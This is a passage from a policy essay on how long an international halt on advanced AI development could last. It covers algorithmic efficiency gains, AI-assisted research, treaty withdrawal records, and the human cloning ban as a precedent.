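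Scher's figure is so high partly because it measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Later developers know the capability is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. In an early example that Ho cites, distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of the original compute. Someone breaking a halt to build a model more capable than any in existence would have no stronger model to distill. So the fastest rates apply mainly to capabilities that existing models have, and the slower rates are probably a better guide to how fast the compute needed for superintelligence would fall.

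### Two worked examples

Suppose a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train on the day of signing, the most that MIRI's draft allows. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, training an equally capable model will take 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, after about 4.2 years. The largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100 chips, could then train it in a week at full speed, down from two years at signing. A single H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025, could do it in under four months.

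That alone would not be a disaster, since the draft lets people keep using models more capable than this one. The danger would come from still more capable models, and nobody knows how capable they would have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods known at signing. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the training run would fit under the legal cap after 6.3 years and below the monitoring floor after 10.5. If it fell tenfold a year, the run would reach those thresholds after three and five years.

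The other example, from Carlsmith, is a rogue actor that keeps working while the leader stops. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a rogue actor with 10% of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings (log2(10)) to catch up, which takes 2.2 years. One with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or 4.4 years. The actor with 1% would need 2.8 years if the halving time were 5 months, and 7.8 years if it were 14 months.

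These calculations cover only compute. Someone breaking a halt also needs skilled staff, electricity and secrecy, so the total cost of cheating falls more slowly than the cost of compute. A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed doesn't mean that the payoff from defecting in the earlier repeated game triples every year.

### Would progress continue under a halt?

Both examples make the implausible assumption that a secret project would improve its methods as fast as the whole field did when it worked openly, with ample money and a rapidly growing workforce.

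Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives figures that suggest how much the workforce matters. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and each doubling of the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If staff had always grown at that pace, all past research would equal about 14 months' work by today's workforce. A secret programme with a tenth of that workforce would need nearly 12 years to match that total and so double efficiency once, compared with about eight months on the old trend.

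This extrapolation is rough because Tadepalli's measure of efficiency mainly concerns the compute needed to run models, not to train them. The estimate is also very uncertain. Doubling the research might make AI anywhere from 1.4 to 5.7 times as efficient. But unless the estimate is badly wrong, a halt that really dispersed the researchers would slow progress a great deal.

Stopping the growth of training runs might slow algorithmic progress further. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the measured progress came from growing compute, and less from new ideas than the trend suggests. They attribute 88% of the gains they could trace (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes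 help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so efficiency kept rising as developers scaled up, even without much new invention. Tadepalli estimates that the part of the gain that didn't depend on scale was only about 9% a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 50 years to fall a hundredfold.

If this is right, the trend that threatens a halt would mostly stop once the halt began. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that AI improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. That would be a problem for a halt, because a ban on research into algorithms might not cover people who select, clean or write training text.

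Limits on experiments would also matter. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ideas that look good in a small model often fail in a big one, and a secret project might not be able to find out which ones will fail. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow during a pause.

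### AI systems as researchers

AI could make up for some of the missing staff. Existing models would stay in use, and some already help to build the next ones. METR, an independent evaluator, studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3× or 3× would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, and it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

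Anthropic similarly says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it delegates a growing share of development to AI, but that AI can't yet design its own successor unaided. OpenAI shows signs of the same trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This is weaker evidence, because writing more code isn't the same as finding better ways to train models.

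If AI cut the halving time from eight months to four, Carlsmith's rogue actor with 1% of the compute would catch up in 2.2 years instead of 4.4. A secret project probably wouldn't get that much help from AI, because it would lack Anthropic's staff, computing power and unreleased models.

The more worrying possibility is that AI research becomes self-sustaining. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with both compute and human staff fixed, which is roughly the position of an undetected secret project. AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't become a bottleneck, and efficiency would have to rise fast enough for the same chips to run more and more automated researchers. In simulations over the plausible range of inputs, the first condition held in 85% of cases, the second in 56%, and both in 49%.

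Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is probably what a secret project would lack most. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report that Epoch AI summarises, argues that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Still, a halt can't safely rely on a shortage of human researchers if there is roughly an even chance that AI can replace them.

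MIRI wanted a halt in place before AI could do this. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and wants governments to control how people run such models, not only how developers train them. Controlling use is much harder, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up only about a terabyte for the largest open models, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Whether today's models already meet Barnett's definition is debatable, but they already speed up research at one leading company, so letting people keep using them is riskier than when MIRI drafted the agreement in 2025.

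### The price of tightening

To offset threefold annual progress by lowering the limits, governments would have to cut both the training cap and the largest unmonitored cluster by two-thirds every year. A cluster limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

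At first, the limits would mostly affect AI companies and the owners of large data centres. Within two or three years, they would reach university departments and small firms with a few chips, many of which have no interest in building superintelligence. Each cut to the limits would also ban some training that was legal the year before. Carlsmith suggests designing the agreement so its limits tighten over time. That might spare leaders a new fight every year, and under MIRI's draft it could stop either founder from vetoing each cut. But people who had never heard of the schedule would still be angry when it reached them.

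Keeping clusters small won't prevent large training runs if people can link the clusters together. Barnett notes that companies and independent groups keep publishing better methods for splitting one training run across many sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies investigate. These measures might work, but the last two would extend a rule about data centres into surveillance of private communications.

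MIRI would rather slow the improvement in methods by restricting research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but say that steady progress would otherwise gradually make the limits ineffective. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by about 7.2×, roughly two years of ordinary progress, and governments might have little warning of another such invention. Someone might also find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less compute, which would make the cap irrelevant.

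The proposed ban would cover only research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of secret research.

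This would affect fewer people than a ban on small clusters, but more severely, and many of them would be influential. Scientists could lose the right to publish or even pursue their own ideas, and would have to explain their work to officials. Some might move to countries that refused to cooperate. Governments would also have to show rivals that they had no classified programme, which might mean opening military sites. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance required to rule out illicit projects with high confidence would be frightening in itself, much more so than controls on chips.

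Governments could also go further than MIRI's draft, which lets chip production continue. Scher and colleagues consider closing the supply chain and decommissioning existing chips, after which a country breaking the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version to keep the benefits of existing AI. Shutting down chips would hurt manufacturers, their investors and everyone who had come to depend on AI at work or at home, and Barnett expects that dependence to grow. He proposes a less burdensome measure, which is to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting computing power from large, easily monitored data centres. This would, however, leave small firms dependent on a handful of cloud companies.

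Barnett also rates how reversible each of these problems is, and lists algorithmic progress among those that are almost impossible to undo. Governments can find smuggled chips, at least in principle, but they can't make people forget a better training method. Once a discovery has made a limit too loose, governments have to lower it permanently, however unpopular the lower limit is.

### A few years or several decades

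Carlsmith estimates that a halt could last a few years, perhaps rather longer, if a large coalition enforced it mainly by controlling compute. Barnett is more pessimistic about relying on compute controls alone and expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. MIRI hopes for a halt lasting decades, which would depend on those research limits.

MIRI and Carlsmith mostly agree about the technology, but they disagree about whether one great power can check what another's scientists are doing. MIRI's best argument is that there are so few top researchers that others would notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce a research ban at home, but much less optimistic that the United States could confirm China had done the same. AI assistance weakens MIRI's argument because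 a secret programme might need fewer top researchers, which would make their absence harder to notice.

On this evidence, it is safer to assume that a halt could last only a few years. The case for a longer halt is stronger than the historical trend suggests, because much of that trend came from growth in staff and compute, which a halt would stop. But that case depends on keeping AI from doing the research instead, and the draft has no strong safeguard against this while people can freely run capable models.

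If research limits did work, hardening would become the more serious concern, because the restrictions could make it harder to show that the danger had passed. Carlsmith notes that sharing alignment research can also reveal how to make AI more capable. Strict rules against capabilities research could therefore delay the safety work the halt was meant to allow.

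## The treaty record: duration, withdrawal and changes of government

Better training methods would make a halt easier to break, but a government would still have to decide to break it. It could cheat in secret or withdraw openly, which is usually legal. Researchers have counted open withdrawals from thousands of treaties and found fewer than the news might suggest. But most of those treaties demanded far less of their members than a halt would, so average withdrawal rates on their own are a poor guide to whether governments would stay in one.

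### How often states leave

Most treaties let their members leave. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, introduced a dataset drawn from a random sample of agreements, which keeps a few famous treaties from dominating the results. The sample grew to 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date, so a halt that nobody could leave would be very unusual.

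The default notice period for withdrawing from a treaty is 12 months under international law, but Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from it. MIRI's draft agreement also requires 12 months. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which would be shorter than roughly seven in ten of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and Finke wants members to be free to respond in time if a holdout starts building one.

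These figures describe what treaties permit. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) shows what governments actually did, using combined records from the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies. Between 1945 and 2004, states left multilateral treaties 1,547 times and ratified them 32,021 times. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member, so a few treaties that turned out badly must account for many of the exits. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those concluded between 1945 and 1949, though these had also had the most time to lose a member.

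In the last five years of the data, exits came to about 0.7% of all ratifications up to then, or 0.14% a year. If each of two parties had that yearly chance of leaving, there would be about a 95% chance that both were still in the agreement after 20 years. With the 5% yearly risk used earlier as an illustration, that chance was 13%.

A halt would probably not match the 95% figure, because some of Helfer's treaties cover matters few governments feel strongly about, such as standardising road signs or the measurement of ships. Some of the exits were also administrative, as when a state ratified a new labour convention and automatically left the old one. Helfer excluded treaties between two countries, treaties with no exit clause, and exit notices that governments retracted before they took effect. The records rarely include a state's reason for leaving.

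A closer comparison is with the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, because they too restrained two rival great powers.

| Treaty | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, alleging Russian violations |
| START | 1994–2009 | Expired |
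| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty later expired |

The four treaties ran for about 88 years in total, counting New START only up to its suspension, and one side pulled out on three occasions. That is a 3.4% risk of a pull-out per treaty each year, which gives a treaty an even chance of lasting 20 years. One more pull-out would lower that chance to 39%, and one fewer would raise it to 63%, so the estimate is very rough. It is probably also too optimistic for a halt, because the nuclear treaties let both sides keep thousands of weapons, while a halt would stop both from building something that many people expect to be enormously profitable.

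An end date doesn't determine how long a treaty lasts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They have never amended its text, and Scher and colleagues note that the Outer Space Treaty has never been amended either. Both have adapted by other means, such as review conferences and additional treaties. Still, if the founders of a halt left out the conditions for ending it, as in the eight comparable treaties Finke examined, they shouldn't count on a later generation to add them.

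### Whether new governments leave

The best evidence on which countries leave, and why, concerns international organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise a dataset they built mainly from news reports, with some help from archives. It records 387 withdrawals from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, with no upward trend. They looked for patterns in these withdrawals using statistical tests, case studies and interviews.

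Countries were more likely to withdraw when their policy preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when their relative power was declining. A declining state bargains now because its position will be worse later, while a rising state can wait. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal, since many populist governments never do so.

A change of government is not among the main predictors of withdrawal, because most new governments keep nearly all their predecessors' commitments. But an election can suddenly move a country's preferences away from those of other members, so some of the effect of a new government may be counted as an effect of diverging preferences. About half of the states that leave an organisation later rejoin it, often after politics at home has changed. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under Reagan, returned under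 George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. A change of government matters much more where a country's main parties disagree about the treaty itself.

The dataset's main limitation is that it covers only organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes bilateral arms treaties. MIRI's proposed coalition would start with two members, too few to qualify, though it would have a secretariat and is meant to add members.

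About 90% of threats to leave are not carried out, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who see withdrawal mostly as a way to bargain. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won better terms on postal charges, and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. A halt could keep all its members and still be weakened this way. If Washington or Beijing threatened to leave unless the cap on training compute was raised, the other might agree to a higher cap to prevent the withdrawal.

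One country's withdrawal doesn't usually lead others to leave. The exceptions tend to follow the departure of a powerful state. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. Losing a founding member also makes an organisation more likely to collapse. A halt led by two founding states would therefore be very vulnerable to either one leaving.

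The United States only partly fits the profile of a country that might leave. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. But when the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, only a handful were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the country belongs. It stayed in the Security Council, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. This suggests that the founders' veto in MIRI's draft, which could make a halt hard to lift, would also help keep the founders in it.

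Leaving an international organisation harms a country, but perhaps not enough to deter a great power. In their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that investors see the departing country as riskier and that other states become less likely to sign treaties with it. The country is also less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council, but this would not affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats. They tested for material losses using economic organisations and found that the losses were limited on average.

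### When a treaty has no exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for treaties. China is a party. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a party can leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Lawyers have never agreed on which treaties qualify. A halt "until it is safe" with no exit clause would probably not allow a country to withdraw on its own, since its purpose would be to hold everyone back until a shared condition was met.

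Some governments have left organizations whose founding treaties didn't mention withdrawal. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies quit the World Health Organization around 1950. Helfer found that in such cases the states returned within a few years, and all sides then agreed to call the absence a pause in participation. Helfer takes this as a sign that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states cooperating.

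A weak state may be unable to leave a treaty, though. Helfer mentions one of the rare treaties that bar unilateral withdrawal, the 1934 agreement on the American lease of Guantánamo Bay, which continues until both governments agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has wanted the base back for more than sixty years. Under a halt with the same rule, a small country with good reason to think the danger was over would be in Cuba's position, while a superpower could probably do what Indonesia did.

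A state may also be able to leave under Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must be unforeseen and radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by its own breach. According to Helfer, no state had won a court case with this argument as of 2005. Helfer's explanation is that governments rarely need it, because most treaties let them leave without giving a reason.

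Finke suggests that a party to an AI agreement would be most likely to invoke Article 62 if a holdout gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That possibility has already been foreseen, so the argument would be weak. MIRI's papers discuss holdouts and better training methods at length, and a lawyer opposing the withdrawal would quote them. A government that thought superintelligence had become safe would face the same problem, since the founders would have written the halt with that change in mind. Article 62 is therefore unlikely to help a party leave a halt that is failing or no longer needed. A great power might cite it anyway, and no court could easily stop it from doing so. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept it either.

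### Three exits and a secret programme

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first. It restricted future technology as well as existing weapons, which makes it one of the better precedents for a halt. It had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

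The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived five changes of American president, including the arrival of Reagan, who badly wanted missile defences. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, within a year of taking office. He argued that the Soviet Union was gone and that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. He did not base the withdrawal on any claim that Russia had cheated. The Clinton administration had also worried about the threat from smaller states, but Clinton had tried to amend the treaty, while Bush preferred to end it. Ending the treaty took both a changed threat and a new government. The day after it lapsed, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate agreement to cut nuclear weapons.

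The United States left and rejoined the Paris climate agreement almost entirely because of changes of government. Countries could not begin to withdraw during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal then took another year. Trump announced an American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election that he lost. Biden rejoined, and the country was out for 107 days. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the three-year bar had long expired, so the second exit took only a year.

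A withdrawal delay can therefore outlast a president only if it is longer than the time left in that president's term. MIRI's draft has a 12-month notice period and no initial period when withdrawal is barred. A president who gave notice in the first month would be out of the halt with almost three years of the term left. A later president could rejoin, but any better training methods found in the meantime would remain known, whereas a country can make up for a few months of extra emissions.

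The landmine withdrawals had a different cause. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines had lost no members until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawals that took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Mainstream parties in these countries had supported the ban for years, and changes of government don't explain why all five left within months of one another. They left because the actions of a country outside the treaty had made it more dangerous to keep the ban. The treaty requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons in full, but this didn't deter them because they were willing to do so.

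Countries could also leave a halt if a holdout made visible progress, and a change of government would not prevent this. The landmine treaty survived in the sense that about 160 countries stayed in it, but those that left were among the countries with the most reason to want mines. A halt that kept 160 members but lost the five most able to build superintelligence would have failed.

Ukraine could not leave because, under the treaty, a country at war must remain a member until the war is over. It instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the text does not provide for suspension, so Ukraine is still formally a member.

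The Biological Weapons Convention has the best membership record of the four, with 189 parties and no withdrawals since it came into force in 1975. It also had one of the worst violations in the history of arms control. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the ban, joined it, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors to look for such a programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

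The convention would look like a complete success if judged only by withdrawals, which show whether a treaty remains in law but miss cheating by its members. A government that is cheating has good reason to stay in, because membership is useful cover. Sometimes governments simply neglect their obligations. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new climate plans seven months after a 2025 deadline. The United States had accused Russia of violations for years before leaving the missile treaty that ended in 2019. The 3.4% yearly risk calculated above is therefore a lower bound on how often such agreements fail, since it excludes cheating that never led to a formal break.

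The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent for a halt's limits on research than for its limits on chips, because a small team of scientists is easier to hide than a data centre.

Helfer observes that a state that withdraws openly, giving notice and accepting scrutiny instead of cheating quietly, shows the rules some respect. Notice also gives the other parties time to react. But if an exit clause makes leaving too easy, governments will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and the others will invest less in complying. Fewer states will join a treaty that is too hard to leave, and those that later want out may cheat instead.

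### Would MIRI's withdrawal article bind a great power?

Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement to be very hard to leave. Article XV gives it unlimited duration and uses the familiar arms-control wording that lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The required 12 months' notice is within the normal range. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

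During those 12 months, the departing state would have to help the coalition certify that it would be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It would have to transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties.

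Their precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty is the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. This is a weak precedent for restraining the United States or China, because the sanctions failed and either country could veto a resolution against itself.

A withdrawing founder would also keep its veto on the Executive Council during the notice period, because nothing in Article XV suspends its seat. It could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory or object to every proposed destination for its chips. The other founder could still act without the council's permission if it was willing to attack a nuclear power.

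A government that had decided to resume AI development would be unlikely to spend its last year in the agreement dismantling the equipment it needed. None of the great-power exits described here involved anything similar. The United States did not disable its missile-defence programme before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because it was leaving in order to build missile defences. A founder that wanted to race would more likely give notice and ignore the rest of the article, or cheat without giving notice.

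The article would still make clear in advance that leaving the treaty doesn't give a state the right to race, which might help officials or legislators who wanted to stay.

Holding a founder to the treaty would require something that works without its cooperation at the time, and Scher and colleagues list some options. The two governments could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. They could require new chips to have locks that stop the chips working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. The draft includes none of these options, though Scher and colleagues think they are available or could be with a little investment. Each would give a foreign rival the power to shut down AI systems on which hospitals, banks and armies might by then depend. A government that sincerely wanted the halt might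 accept that in order to bind its successors, but the rival could also use that power against them in any other dispute.

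## Case study: the ban on human reproductive cloning

The ban on human reproductive cloning has lasted for nearly thirty years. There is no global treaty for a great power to withdraw from, and there is no proof that anyone has ever cloned a child. People who think a halt on AI could last sometimes cite this record, and the 2023 open letter listed human cloning as a precedent for its six-month pause. The record supports them only if the ban is the main reason there are no clones, and at least two of the several rival explanations look stronger.

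### How cloning works

Scientists clone mammals by somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or a sperm. Scientists remove an egg's nucleus, which contains nearly all its DNA, and replace it with the nucleus of a somatic cell, usually using a jolt of electricity to fuse the two. If this works, the egg starts to divide and becomes an embryo (Steinbock, 2006, *Reproductive Cloning*). Almost all the embryo's genes come from whoever supplied the somatic cell, so that person is in effect its much older identical twin.

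In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer a cloned embryo to a womb to develop into a baby. In research cloning, which supporters often call therapeutic cloning, scientists let the embryo grow for several days and then remove its stem cells, which destroys it. They hoped to turn those cells into tissue that the donor's immune system would accept.

Britain and Singapore allow research cloning but forbid anyone to transfer a cloned embryo to a womb. Many people believe an embryo has the same moral status as a child, and some of them think this arrangement is worse than cloning babies, because scientists may create embryos but must then destroy them.

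### From Dolly to national bans

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in July 1996. The news broke in February 1997, and the next day President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to advise on human cloning.

The commission's members could agree on only one objection, that cloning was unsafe. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and a similar effort in humans would probably lead to many miscarriages and some very sick children. The commission recommended continuing the moratorium on federal funding and passing a law against reproductive cloning by anyone. The law would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and an expert body would review the science and the ethics before then.

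Critics accused the commission of avoiding the moral questions. Steinbock replies that its members held very different views and couldn't agree on those questions in the time they had. But Steinbock also sees why the critics were unhappy. Many opponents of cloning wanted a ban that would last even if cloning became safe, and an objection based only on safety could not support one.

Members of both parties in Congress introduced bills to ban human reproductive cloning after Dolly the sheep was cloned, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but members disagreed about cloned embryos. One side wanted to ban all human cloning, while the other wanted to ban only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. Opponents of the narrower ban called it "clone-and-kill". The House passed a total ban in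 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never did.

The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. It limits federal funding, and some states, such as Arizona and Arkansas, ban the practice. The Food and Drug Administration also claims authority over any attempt, and used that authority in 2001 to stop a laboratory in West Virginia.

Other governments moved faster. In November 1997 the members of UNESCO adopted a nonbinding declaration that reproductive cloning is contrary to human dignity and should not be permitted. In 1998 the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights across the continent, opened a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol binds the countries that ratify it, but Britain and Germany, which have their own bans, have never joined.

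Britain's ban shows how little resistance these laws met. Soon after Dolly, the country's fertility regulator had announced that cloning needed a licence and that it would not grant one for treatment. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts how the Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to all cloning, then asked the courts to declare that the existing law didn't cover cloned embryos. In November 2001 a judge agreed, which left cloning unregulated. Parliament made reproductive cloning a crime within three weeks.

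A few countries tried the kind of temporary ban that the American commission had wanted. Israel passed a five-year ban at the end of 1998 and renewed it more than once. Russia's 2002 law, which *Variations and voids* lists as the "Law on the Temporary Prohibition of Human Cloning", also ran for five years. It lapsed in 2007, and no Russian scientist seems to have cloned anyone in the three years before parliament restored it. The restored ban has no end date and stays in force until a law setting out how people may use cloning takes effect, though Russia still calls it temporary. A ban with a sunset clause therefore became open-ended, which is what Matthew Barnett feared in the 2023 debate on pausing AI.

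It is unclear how many countries ban reproductive cloning today. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) says that most jurisdictions prohibit it, but earlier counts don't support that. BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies* reports that in 2007 about 50 UN members had laws against it and 140 did not. A few years later, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* put the number at about 60, or under a third of all countries. The total has probably grown since. China, for example, made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned human embryo.

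Counting statutes also understates the restrictions. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found seven with no national legislation on cloning, but warned that cloning was not necessarily unregulated there. Even so, dozens of countries have probably never forbidden cloning in any form, and nobody has shown that a clone was born in any of them.

### The treaty that failed

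In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning. The treaty looked easy to write, because no government wanted to clone people and scientists favoured a ban. According to Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*, 63 academies of science called for one, provided that research cloning remained legal.

Countries negotiating a treaty on human cloning disagreed about whether to ban it for research as well as reproduction. Costa Rica, with American support, proposed banning all human cloning. Belgium proposed a ban on reproductive cloning only, which would have let each state decide about research. Neither side would accept the other's text, and they gave up on a treaty after nearly four years.

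Italy offered a compromise, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 as the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to ban human cloning of every kind "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that oppose research cloning can read this as condemning it, while those that allow it can say that their research doesn't violate human dignity. One diplomat told The Scientist that the ambiguity was intentional (*UN bans reproductive cloning*). The declaration isn't binding and carries no penalties.

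A 2007 report from the United Nations University tried to revive the idea of an international ban. According to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, the report judged that the most politically viable option was a binding ban on reproductive cloning alone, with each country setting its own rules on cloning for research. It also urged governments to prepare laws to protect clones from abuse, because without a ban someone was bound to produce one. No such treaty has been adopted, and no human clone has appeared.

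The talks on a treaty to ban human reproductive cloning failed even though every participant opposed the practice. Negotiators on AI could face the same problem. Two governments might both fear superintelligence and still refuse to sign because one wants the agreement to cover ordinary commercial models and the other doesn't.

### Claims of cloned babies

*Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) describes several people who announced in the first years after Dolly that they would clone a human. Richard Seed, a physicist, got a lot of publicity but seems to have done nothing. Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, both fertility doctors, said they had started cloned pregnancies but never announced a birth.

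The strangest claim came from Clonaid, an organisation founded by the Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people. It ran the West Virginia laboratory that American regulators shut down, then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed an independent DNA test, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, and very few people believe its claims.

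A more respectable claim also proved false. Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist, reported in 2004 and 2005 that his team had cloned human embryos for research and taken stem cells from them. Investigators found he had made up the results.

These announcements probably strengthened the ban. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021) lists Antinori and the Raëlians among the reasons individual countries acted. They were very easy opponents for legislators, because no large company or patients' group was lobbying against the ban and voting against a cult carried little political risk.

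A DNA test could settle any public claim, but nobody is searching for secret clones, and a cloned child would look like any other child who strongly resembled a relative. Nobody has proved a cloned birth, but one could have happened unnoticed. This uncertainty matters little for cloning, because a secret clone would endanger hardly anyone except the child and the woman who carried it. A halt on superintelligence would need much greater certainty that nobody was secretly breaking it, because a violation could endanger far more people.

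### Why nobody seems to have done it

For most of the ban's history, an attempt to clone a person would have failed. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone primates, and by 2007 it had produced stem cells but no baby monkeys. The team did not clone human embryos that lived long enough to yield stem cells until 2013. A Chinese group led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first monkeys cloned from somatic cells in January 2018. (The earlier cloned monkey that Steinbock mentions was made with DNA from an embryo's cell.) So there was little for the ban to prevent in its first sixteen years, and people have known for less than nine years that cloning from somatic cells can produce a living primate.

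It remains a very inefficient method, as the main results for sheep and monkeys show.

| Animal, and year of announcement | Embryos transferred | Births that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | 29 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | about 80 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 0 |
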